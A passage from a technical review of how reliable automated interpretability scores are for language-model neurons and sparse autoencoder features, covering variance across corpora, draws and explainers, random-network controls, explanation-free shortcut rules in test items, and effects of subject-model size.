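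Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain that a negative value is a bad estimate, since a share of variance cannot be negative. They also warn against using this simple formula when a run shifts all scores together, as in the last column. Two other formulas can handle such shifts, "absolute agreement", which counts the shift as error and gives 0.67 here, and "consistency", which ignores it and gives 1. Van der Ben and colleagues used the simple formula for draws and absolute agreement for the other choices.

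### The explainer compared with other choices

The table gives the intraclass correlations, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
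| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Replacing Gemini Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the explainer left detection scores fairly stable, changed simulation scores considerably, and changed fuzzing scores so much that the confidence intervals include zero. But for every score except fuzzing, changing the corpus or drawing new passages changed individual features' scores much more than changing the explainer did.

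This ranking may depend on the two explainers. Both are small, inexpensive models of similar ability, and replacing a weak explainer with a strong one could have a larger effect. GPT-4o-mini also writes longer explanations. Limiting both models' explanations to ten words lowered simulation and detection scores on Apertus but hardly changed them on Pythia, so explanation length can also matter.

Some of the corpus effect may be legitimate, because a feature can mean different things in different kinds of text. One Pythia feature received an explanation about bacterial infections on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub code, and both explanations scored well on simulation (0.87 and 0.79). Van der Ben and colleagues argue that this can't account for the whole effect, since scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

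Paraphrasing had little effect on simulation and detection scores, which suggests that they depend more on an explanation's meaning than on its exact wording. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could make the scores look more stable than they are. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia, the intraclass correlation was slightly lower for simulation (0.797) and slightly higher for detection (0.868), so this concern seems minor for those two scores. For purity, the correlation fell from 0.650 to 0.459.

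### Stable averages and unstable rankings

The average scores barely show the effect of the explainer:

| Score | Pythia, Gemini Flash | Pythia, GPT-4o-mini | Apertus, Gemini Flash | Apertus, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.740 | 0.753 | 0.672 | 0.709 |
| Detection | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.617 | 0.623 |
| Fuzzing | 0.555 | 0.550 | 0.520 | 0.525 |
| Purity | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.564 | 0.589 |

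There is no sign that Gemini Flash, as the scorer, consistently scored its own explanations higher. On Pythia, the two explainers' average simulation scores differ by only 0.013. The differences on individual features are much larger and go in both directions, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, as implied by the intraclass correlation of 0.568 and the spread of the scores.

To see how this affects the choice of the most interpretable features, van der Ben and colleagues compared the top $k$ features under two conditions. The Jaccard index $J$ is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two random lists drawn from $N$ features, the index would be about $k/(2N-k)$, and the "lift" is the observed index divided by this value. For example, with 250 features and lists of ten, the chance value is 10/490, or about 0.02. Two lists that share four features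 have an index of 4/16 = 0.25 and a lift of about 12.

The lifts on Pythia mean that the two explainers' top-ten lists share four features for simulation, three for fuzzing, six for purity and only one for detection. Detection's low overlap is odd because it has the highest intraclass correlation. Ties are a likely reason. A yes-or-no test on ten activating and ten random passages produces scores in steps of 0.05, so many features tie and the choice of a top ten is partly arbitrary. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the best features differ between explainers.

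For simulation, the top-ten lists from different draws or corpora overlapped no more than random lists would, with lifts between 0.68 and 0.97. Researchers who use these scores to select features for closer study or for steering a model's output could therefore get an almost entirely different selection if they repeated the evaluation with new passages.

Average scores are much easier to reproduce than scores for individual features, at least for detection. Pythia's average detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora, although the intraclass correlation was 0.151. This may also be why Paulo and colleagues found little difference between using the autoencoder's own training text and using another dataset. They compared the overall distribution of scores, which can stay the same even when individual features' scores change.

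*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides independent evidence that average scores are stable. The study repeated the automated interpretability test from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, with five random seeds. This test resembles detection and uses 1,000 random features. On an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between seeds. The standard deviation fell to 0.002 when every run used the same 1,000 features. Three other autoencoders, including ones for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results.

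Chanin calculates from this noise that two single-seed averages must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. This threshold applies only when the explainer and scorer stay the same. If two studies use different scorers, a difference above 0.016 may not be reliable, because changing the scorer alone can shift an average by 0.05 or more.

### A shift shared by all features

Average simulation scores varied across draws. On Pythia, the five averages were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. One feature's explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, was nearly the same in every draw, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 each time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the test passages caused the instability, since the explanation hardly changed.

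Chance in sampling cannot explain these averages, because it should mostly cancel out over the 239 features, and the last average is about eight standard errors below zero. The averages on Apertus also follow almost the same pattern: 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Two unrelated subject models should not have the same good and bad draws by chance. A plausible cause is that, in each draw, the code used the same random seed for every feature and so picked passages of the same ranks or put them in the same order.

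The simple formula for the intraclass correlation is wrong here because the draws shifted all features together. Its negative values therefore do not support van der Ben and colleagues' description of the rankings as less consistent than chance. With the shift removed, the published averages and standard deviations give a rough consistency estimate of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, so individual features were still reshuffled almost completely. But the shift accounts for over two-fifths of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores across draws, and a study that randomised the passages separately for each feature might find a much smaller draw effect.

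### Pipeline choices and autoencoder architectures

The study's central claim is that these four choices together cause more variance in scores than the autoencoder's architecture does. To compare them, van der Ben and colleagues modelled each score as a sum of independent random effects, such as those of the feature, the corpus and the draw, and estimated the variance of each. The table gives each effect's percentage share of the variance, from their appendix, again with Pythia first.

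| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The explainer never accounts for more than 11 per cent of the variance, and the corpus or the draw is the largest source in every case but one. The main text gives somewhat different figures, such as 59 per cent instead of 50 for the effect of draws on Pythia's simulation scores, but the pattern is the same.

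The shares in each row add up to about 100 per cent and exclude the variance between features, although the statistical model includes it. They therefore show how the five sources compare with one another, but not how large any of them is relative to real differences between features. The shares are also approximate because the design is only partly crossed. Each experiment varied only one choice, so the data cannot show whether, for example, the explainer matters more on one corpus than on another.

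Another weakness of the comparison with architecture is that different autoencoders have different features, so we can't follow an individual feature across architectures as we can across explainers. Researchers usually compare architectures by their average scores, so the next table gives, for each choice, the gap between the highest and lowest average on Pythia.

| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
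|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.138 | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| Draw | 0.646 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Explainer | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Paraphrase | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Architecture | 0.154 | 0.021 | 0.009 |

These gaps are not strictly comparable, since comparing more conditions tends to produce a wider range. Still, architecture changed the average simulation score more than ten times as much as the explainer did. The choice between these two explainers probably wouldn't reverse a comparison of architectures based on average simulation scores, but using a different corpus for each architecture could.

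The choice of features can matter just as much. On Apertus, the default setup averaged 0.49, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.67 on simulation in four of the experiments, although the corpus, explainer and autoencoder type were nominally the same. In the architecture experiment, the Matryoshka autoencoder scored 0.68, well above BatchTopK's 0.51 but about equal to the 0.67 that BatchTopK scored in the explainer experiment. The experiments probably differed in how many rarely active features they included. In the corpus experiment, only about half of the Apertus features had ten activating passages, and a score based on fewer passages is less precise.

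Small differences between architectures are hard to detect even with a more precise test. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder, each from three random seeds, and scored them repeatedly during training. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants beyond chance, and the automated interpretability score was not one of them. Differences between training runs and between checkpoints of the same run were larger than any effect of the variant.

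None of these experiments isolates the effect of the subject model's size. Apertus has 50 times as many parameters as Pythia, but its autoencoder also has four times as many features, and the two models differ in training data and in the threshold for counting a feature as active. Van der Ben and colleagues use the second model to check whether their findings hold more widely, and do not attribute differences between the two to size.

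### Conflicting evidence on fuzzing

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every choice they varied and should not be used alone. In Paulo and colleagues' study, fuzzing correlated better with human ratings than any other method, at 0.69. The first result is about reliability and the second about validity, but they conflict because low reliability limits validity. If a score's errors are random, its correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability. The highest intraclass correlation for fuzzing, 0.349, would limit its correlation with human ratings to about 0.59, and most of the other values would set a lower limit. The fuzzing test that Paulo and colleagues used was therefore probably more reliable than the ones van der Ben and colleagues evaluated.

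One difference is that Paulo and colleagues used ten times as many test items per feature. If fuzzing scores vary as much between features as they did in that experiment (a standard deviation of roughly 0.14 around a median of 0.76), random error from the choice of items would limit the intraclass correlation to about 0.95 with 200 items and 0.67 with 20. Too few items could therefore explain some of the low reliability, but not values as low as 0.13.

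The low scores probably matter more. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, so there were few real differences between features to measure. In the explainer experiment, the scores also had a standard deviation of only 0.04 to 0.06. A scorer that was right 55 per cent of the time on both correct and wrong marks would produce a spread of about 0.11 by luck alone. The smaller spread suggests that Gemini Flash gave almost every item the same answer. EleutherAI had similarly seen Llama 3 70B accept nearly all marks. The verdict on fuzzing may therefore apply only to this combination of scorer, prompt and test items.

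## Control conditions: shuffled explanations, random networks and rules that ignore the explanation

A score supports an explanation only to the extent that it exceeds what the evaluator would give to a wrong explanation, or to a unit with no learned pattern. Researchers have measured this baseline by giving the scorer random or shuffled explanations, by replacing the network or autoencoder with a random one, and by looking for rules that pass the test without using the explanation. If a stronger evaluator raises the baseline along with the score, part of the increase in score does not come from better explanations.

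### Random explanations and random features

Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B random explanations for features of Gemma 2 9B. The median score was 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, where chance is 0.5, and −0.02 on simulation. The middle half of the fuzzing scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.57, which is wider than the range of about 0.48 to 0.52 that chance alone would produce with 200 test items. Some random explanations probably fit their feature partly by accident, and others fit the non-activating passages better. A fuzzing score of 0.57 is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation, because a quarter of random explanations score at least that high.

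Paulo and colleagues also built an untrained autoencoder from 131,072 random directions, counting only the 50 most active features on each token as active. The explainer received passages that activated the feature, so it could describe any pattern that existed. The median scores were 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The neurons of Llama 3.1 8B did no better, with 0.55 and 0.53, while autoencoder features for the same model reached 0.81 and 0.83. The comparison with neurons is rough because the random autoencoder was modeled on the autoencoders for Gemma.

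A better scorer should affect these two floors differently. In the simple model of yes-or-no tests given earlier, an imperfect scorer shrinks the distance between every explanation's score and 0.5 by the same proportion. A random explanation's score is already close to 0.5, so it stays there with any scorer. Suppose an ideal reader would score 0.56 for a random direction and 0.84 for a trained feature. Raising the scorer's rate of agreement with that reader from 0.85 to 0.95 raises the random direction's score from 0.54 to 0.55 and the trained feature's from 0.74 to 0.81. Paulo and colleagues did not repeat these controls with their other scorers, so the prediction is untested.

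Controls can score higher in other pipelines. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B while holding parts of them at or near random values. GPT-4o-mini explained and scored 200 features from each autoencoder, using 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages per feature. The average score was 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for one whose feature directions were kept near their random starting points. With only 200 features from each, this gap could be due to chance.

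However, the second autoencoder was far from random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which left up to 36 per cent of each direction's squared length free to change. The encoder, which determines when a feature fires, trained without restriction. In a stricter version, Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder's directions at random values and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder. About 30 per cent of these features still scored above 0.7. In Paulo and colleagues' random autoencoder, only a quarter of the features scored above 0.59 on detection. The two studies differ in evaluator, subject model and the way features become active, so a floor measured in one pipeline can't be used for another.

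### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A different control is to train the autoencoder normally but on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomised versions:

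- one with all weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
- one with the same treatment, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input and output;
- the model's original weights from before training.

Another control used the trained model but replaced every input token's vector with fresh random noise. A word then has no consistent representation, so this control should score at chance.

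Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders at several layers of each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. They used a compressed Llama 3.1 70B to write and score the explanations, and measured fuzzing and detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 at chance. On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised networks overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored further below the trained ones. If scores vary between features as much as in Paulo and colleagues' experiment, comparing 100 features with 100 others could miss a difference of about 0.04, so the overlap does not prove that the scores are equal.

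This is compatible with the random autoencoder's 0.55 because the two controls randomise different things. A network with random weights still gives each token its own vector, so an autoencoder trained on its activations can learn to recognise individual tokens, whereas an autoencoder made of random directions has no such training. Heap and colleagues tested this idea by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, which is low if the feature fires on one token and high if it fires on many. Features of randomised networks mostly had low entropy at every layer. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some features with high entropy also had high scores. The trained networks therefore had more complex features that the explainer could describe, but this difference did not appear in the average score.

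In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the paper, one commenter gave the same explanation, that "activates on this token" is the easiest hypothesis for a language model to find and apply. Another expected the features of random networks to be much worse, and blamed the evaluation method. The thread also quotes a check that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Many features fired on single tokens such as "span" or "file", and Anthropic's researchers could not find sensible explanations for the rest. Heap and colleagues note that automated scores in that study separated random from trained networks, which fits the larger gap they found in small models.

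Heap and colleagues used only one evaluator, so they could not test whether a stronger one would separate the trained and random networks better. Their examples suggest that it might separate them less well. They print three sampled features for each randomised version of Pythia-6.9B, and each feature's strongest activations fall on a single token. Llama 70B often failed to identify that token. It described a feature that fires on "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. It described a feature that fires on "small" as adjectives of size. A better explainer would probably name the token, which would raise the score. Upgrading the explainer could therefore help a random network at least as much as a trained one.

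Measures other than explanation scores distinguish trained networks from random ones more clearly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high detection scores for a randomly initialised GPT-2, but the network's features did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained with a different random seed. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how many of a layer's input features influence each output feature, and these connections were always much sparser in trained networks than in random ones. Neither measure depends on the choice of explainer or scorer.

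### Rules that pass without the explanation

A scorer can also do well if the test items reveal the answers. Chen looked for explanation-free rules, which predict the answer from how an item was built, without reading the explanation. The clearest case is a set of fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each feature has about twenty activating excerpts of 17 tokens, cut so that the strongest activation usually falls on the ninth token, in the centre. The pipeline marks the strongly active tokens in these excerpts, so the centre token is almost always marked. In the non-activating excerpts, it marks positions drawn with a fixed random seed, which almost never include the centre.

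A rule that answers yes whenever the centre token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that originally scored these items averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia stores the scorers' verdicts but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code was used. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts were instead placed uniformly at random, the centre rule would score 0.880. It would then beat the original scorer on only 523 of 1,001 runs, which could be chance.

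Another rule uses the number of marks in each excerpt. For a given feature, the pipeline gives every non-activating excerpt the same number of marks, which is usually more than the activating excerpts have (an average of 3.6 against 1.9). The rule answers no whenever an excerpt has exactly that number, and it scores 0.969. This result is more reliable because the counts follow from the stored activations and do not depend on the inferred seed.

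The success of any such rule has a simple formula. If the rule says yes to a share $p_+$ of the activating items and a share $p_-$ of the others, then

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p_+ - p_-).$$

Chen also built items with the current version of delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library for automated interpretability. In its default mode, delphi marks the same position in every non-activating passage, but only 4.3 per cent of activating passages have a mark there. A rule that outputs yes when this position is unmarked has $p_+ = 0.957$ and $p_- = 0$, so it scores 0.978. If the marks were distributed identically in both classes, every rule that uses only the marks would have $p_+ = p_-$ and score 0.5.

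Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, which needs no explanations, partly prevents the scorer from using the number of marked tokens as a clue. In the passage that does not activate the feature, they mark random tokens, matching the average number marked in the activating passages, rounded down. Detection tests have no marked tokens, so rules that rely on marks do not apply to them.

Simulation tests have clues of their own:

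| Test items | Explanation-free rule | Rule | Language model or other scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Is the centre token marked? | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | How many marks are there? | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | Is the centre token marked? | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | How many marks are there? | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 small excerpts | Predict activity on the centre token | 0.720 | 0.478 (Jev) |
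| Simulation, GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity in the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |

The Gemma rows cover only 12 features and use longer excerpts in which the strongest activation can appear anywhere. This removes the centre clue but leaves the counting clue.

The rule in the last row uses only the order of the passages. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating passages first, and predicting the same activity on every token of those five beats GPT-4's simulation on 287 of 400 neurons. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data. GPT-4 did not have the order, but the result shows how well a predictor can score on a top-and-random set just by telling top passages from random ones. A predictor that knew each passage's true average activation, but nothing about individual tokens, would score 0.288.

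### Passages without the position clue

A scorer's use of the explanation is easier to measure on passages where position doesn't help predict the activations. Chen first joined four excerpts into one longer passage, but position still predicted the peaks, which now fell in the middle of each excerpt. A rule that used these midpoints scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476.

Chen then cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the peak fell at a random position. Of the 49 GPT-2 small features, 48 had five activating passages and five random ones, and one had eight passages in total. Predicting activity on the centre token now scored 0.003, and the best single position, chosen afterwards, scored only 0.015. The table compares real explanations with shuffled ones from other units.

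| Test | Scorer | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, ordinary text | Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Simulation, ordinary text | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 XL neurons | Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Detection, GPT-2 small excerpts | Jev | 0.803 | 0.504 |

On ordinary text, replacing Llama 8B with Jev as the scorer raised the score by 0.137 with real explanations but did not raise it with shuffled ones, so the whole gain depended on having the right explanation. This is the most direct evidence that a stronger scorer can raise the score for real explanations without also raising it for shuffled ones, although it comes from two scorers and one autoencoder.

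Chen also tested whether the position clue distorts the ranking of features, and the results suggested that it does not. Jev's scores on the original excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.512 with the centre rule's scores, but 0.732 with Jev's own scores on ordinary text. Chen had decided in advance to call the ranking distorted only if the first correlation was reliably higher than the second. The scores themselves were lower on ordinary text for 44 of the 49 features, but the clue may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets of text also differ in passage length and in their mix of activating and random passages.

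The ranking test was not very sensitive. On synthetic rankings that mixed the clue with genuine scores, it first detected distortion when the clue had a weight of 0.6. A related test compared which of a feature's explanations scored best on the excerpts and on the ordinary text. The same explanation scored best on both for 36 of 49 features, but the best explanation differed between two halves of the same set about as often as it did between the two sets. With so few passages per feature, Chen could neither show nor rule out that the choice of set changes which explanation scores best.

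### What a stronger scorer might gain from clues

On the Neuronpedia fuzzing items, both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B scored well below what is achievable from the marks alone. A newer model could therefore gain more than 0.1 just by noticing how the marks are placed, and a researcher who saw only the higher score could mistake the gain for better use of the explanations.

Nobody has shown that an upgraded scorer gains in this way. In the few stored items where the centre clue points to the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it. They accepted 9 or 10 of 11 activating excerpts whose centre token was unmarked, and rejected all five non-activating excerpts whose centre token was marked. Paulo and colleagues' test with random explanations also suggests that scorers don't rely on the marks alone. Llama 70B scored 0.51 on fuzzing, and it should have scored well above that if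 it had relied on the marks regardless of the explanation, assuming that their items contained similar clues. It is less clear whether scorers use the counting clue. They did better on features where the counting rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but this might only mean that sharply firing features are easier for both.

Training is a more obvious way for a scorer to learn the clues than prompting. On Neuronpedia's excerpts, Chen's small text encoder trained without explanations still reached 83 per cent of the score it reached when trained with them. The version trained with explanations kept only 31 per cent of its score when Chen shuffled them, so the shuffled control greatly understated how much a model could score on these items without an explanation. A scorer may combine a clue with the explanation and stop predicting activity when the explanation plainly doesn't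 fit. A low score with shuffled explanations shows that the scorer needs the explanation, but not that the score it loses comes from understanding it.

### High-scoring explanations on constructed text

Some test sets are also unlikely to reveal that an explanation is wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. If the explanation is right, the neuron should fire on those words or phrases. A second set contained text that does activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the explanation. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

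The neurons fired on only 64 per cent of the text that the explanations described (the precision), and the explanations covered only 50 per cent of the text on which the neurons fired (the recall). One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired for Wednesday but not for Thursday. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the study paired explanations with random neurons. The explanations therefore contained information about their neurons, but much less than a simulation score of 0.8 suggests. Among these neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, perhaps partly because all the simulation scores were high and so varied little.

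An example from the paper explains how a faulty explanation can score so well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but the explanation says "year 2000 and 2001". A top-and-random set has five top passages, all containing "2000", and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the random five does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005 .$$

In the other 99.5 per cent of cases, the explanation can receive a perfect score. A better simulator would not help, because a simulator that applied the explanation perfectly would make no errors on those passages. On text constructed to contain equal numbers of both years, precision would be 0.5.

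The study also tested whether the explained neurons affect the model's output. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is", but selected neurons are given the activations they had for the same sentence with 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the output should be 2001. Neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations and scores changed the output about as often as randomly chosen neurons, or somewhat more often when the explanations were about numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words changed it far more often than either group. This last method had an advantage because it selected neurons using the test inputs themselves, but its results show that neurons with an effect existed and that choosing by explanations and scores mostly missed them.

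## Comparing subject models of different sizes

In 2023, Bills and colleagues varied the sizes of the subject model, the explainer and the simulator. Scores rose slowly as the explainer grew and fell sharply as the subject grew ("plummet," in Atkinson and Feucht's summary). If the cause of this drop lies in the networks themselves, the method works worst on the large models that OpenAI most wants to interpret.

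The decline has three main possible explanations. The units of larger networks may be harder to describe in a short phrase, because they respond to more unrelated things or to more abstract patterns. Larger networks may also have more late layers, which would lower the average score if late layers score badly. Finally, the evaluator may have made more mistakes on the larger networks' units, even where a good short description existed. These explanations can overlap, because a low score in a late layer may itself be due to the units or to the evaluator.

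### Do later layers score lower?

OpenAI suggested that later layers are harder to explain, and scores in GPT-2 XL did fall with depth. Two studies with other methods found the same pattern. Atkinson and Feucht describe one by Singh, Hsu and colleagues, in which a language model writes text that fits an explanation. The score is how much more strongly this text activates the unit than unrelated text does. For features of BERT, an older language model, scores were worse in later layers. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that represents each neuron as a graph of the token sequences that activate it. The graphs' precision and recall were high in early layers and gradually declined. This method doesn't need a language model to write or apply explanations, so mistakes in those steps can't have caused the decline. But a graph of token sequences is poorly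 suited to describing a neuron that responds to a topic or a tone.

Newer studies disagree about the effect of depth. Choi and colleagues scored every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose. They found the same curve with three explainers, so it is unlikely to come from one explainer's weaknesses, though the same simulator was used to score all three sets of explanations. For autoencoder features of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found the lowest scores in the first few layers and no change after that. Heap and colleagues studied Pythia models of several sizes and found that scores declined with depth in the three smallest but not in the 1B model.

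| Subject model | Units | Score | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Neurons | Simulation | Falls |
| BERT | Features | Activation on generated text | Falls |
| SoLU models (a transformer variant) | Neurons | Precision and recall of graphs | Falls gradually |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Neurons | Simulation | Falls to layer 11, then rises |
| Gemma 2 9B | Autoencoder features | Fuzzing, detection | Rises at first, then flat |
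| Pythia 70M, 160M, 410M | Autoencoder features | Fuzzing, detection | Falls |
| Pythia 1B | Autoencoder features | Fuzzing, detection | No overall fall |

A deeper network can have the same average score as a shallower one even if scores fall with depth. Suppose the first layer averages 0.40 and each further layer scores 0.01 less. A 12-layer network then averages 0.345 and a 24-layer network 0.285. But if scores fall from 0.40 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last regardless of the number of layers, both networks average 0.345. Depth can therefore explain the effect of size only if a layer's score depends on its distance from the input and not just on its relative position. Comparing networks of different depths layer by layer would show whether it does.

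Late layers may also score badly because the standard explanation describes when a feature fires rather than how it affects the output. Paulo and colleagues point out that to explain when a feature fires, an explainer has to approximate everything the subject model computed up to that point, which may be difficult if the model is highly capable. The feature's effect on the output may still be simple. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation, but its detection score is only 0.6 because no simple description covers the text on which it fires.

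Intervention scoring tests this idea. The subject model writes text while a feature's activation is increased, and a scorer then judges how much more likely that text makes a description of the feature's effect. Later layers had higher intervention scores, probably because they are closer to the output. Features with low fuzzing scores also tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some late-layer features that look uninterpretable on the usual tests may therefore be easy to describe by their effect on the output.

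### Harder units or a weaker evaluator?

Some of OpenAI's results show that scores depend on the units being explained. Scores rose when the researchers trained subject models with different activation functions, which turn a neuron's input into its activation. The researchers also searched for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, that would be easier to explain. Starting with a random direction in layer 10, they had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, then adjusted the direction to bring its real activations closer to the simulated ones, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718 on top-and-random sets, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

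GPT-4 can therefore get high scores on suitable units, and its weakness as an evaluator does not limit scores to the low level seen for neurons. However, the search selected directions that GPT-4 could explain. The search does not show that the neurons lacked good explanations, since GPT-4 may have failed to find them.

GPT-4 is also unlikely to have lacked the relevant concepts, since it is thought to have about 1.75 trillion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the subject model, GPT-2 XL. But a capable explainer can still miss a pattern if it is given only a few excerpts, and Atkinson and Feucht report that GPT-4 had also not reached human quality as a simulator.

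Choi and colleagues found that when their human expert's explanation of a neuron scored badly, the automated explainer's tended to score badly too. This suggests that some neurons are hard for any explainer. However, the same simulator scored both sets of explanations, so a pattern it could not simulate would have lowered both scores. The correlation also appeared with a second simulator, which makes this cause less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the two simulators may have similar weaknesses.

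Other evidence suggests that low scores are partly due to the explainer. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used several cooperating language-model agents to explain polysemantic neurons. The agents break a neuron's activations into small components of meaning, group these into separate meanings and revise each explanation using the neuron's real activations. These explanations correlated significantly better with the activations than explanations written in a single pass, so the single-pass procedure accounts for part of such neurons' low scores. Whether the neurons count as "hard to explain" depends partly on how long an explanation may be, since covering several meanings usually takes more words.

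None of these experiments compares subject models of different sizes. They show that both the units and the evaluator can lower scores, but not which of them accounts for the decline that Bills and colleagues found.

### How the evaluator can create or hide a trend

Comparing scores across studies can be misleading when subject models of different sizes were scored by different models. In the error model for detection scores, $\mathrm{BA} = 0.5 + (2q-1)(B-0.5)$, $B$ is the balanced accuracy that an ideal reader of the explanation would reach, and $q$ is the probability that the scorer agrees with that reader. Suppose one study scores a small subject model, for which $B$ is 0.80, with a scorer whose $q$ is 0.85. The score is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.71. A later study scores a larger model, for which $B$ is only 0.76, with a better scorer whose $q$ is 0.95. The larger model's score is higher, at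 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.26, or about 0.73, even though its explanations are worse.

Using the old scorer for both models would have shown the decline, because the larger model would have scored 0.68. But the old scorer might also be less reliable on the larger model's units, for instance because their explanations contain more conditions to check. If $q$ falls to 0.80 on those units and $B$ is 0.80 for both models, the larger model again scores 0.68, but the apparent decline is false because the explanations for both models are equally good.

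| Comparison | Ideal accuracy $B$ | Agreement $q$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, old scorer | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Larger model, better scorer | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Larger model, old scorer, equally reliable | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Larger model, old scorer, less reliable | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The scores in the last two rows are 0.682 and 0.680, so close that we could not distinguish a real decline from a false one with any realistic number of test items. Small changes in reliability are enough to produce a false decline. At an ideal accuracy of 0.80, each drop of 0.05 in $q$ lowers the score by 0.03.

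Rescoring both models with a better scorer could help distinguish the cases. If the explanations are worse for the larger model, the gap between their scores grows. In the example, it rises from 0.028 to 0.036 when $q$ increases from 0.85 to 0.95 for both models. If the old scorer was less reliable on the larger model, the gap should shrink as the scorer improves. With $q$ at 0.95 for the small model and 0.93 for the larger one, it would fall from 0.03 to about 0.01. This test requires at least two subject models and two scorers in every combination, so it can't be done with the results from Bills and colleagues, who scaled one of the three models at a time.

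Even with a perfect scorer, the explainer's effect on the scores would remain unknown. The ideal accuracy $B$ is a property of the explanation, so it falls both when a unit has no good short description and when the explainer fails to find one. An explainer can also work better on one subject model than on another.

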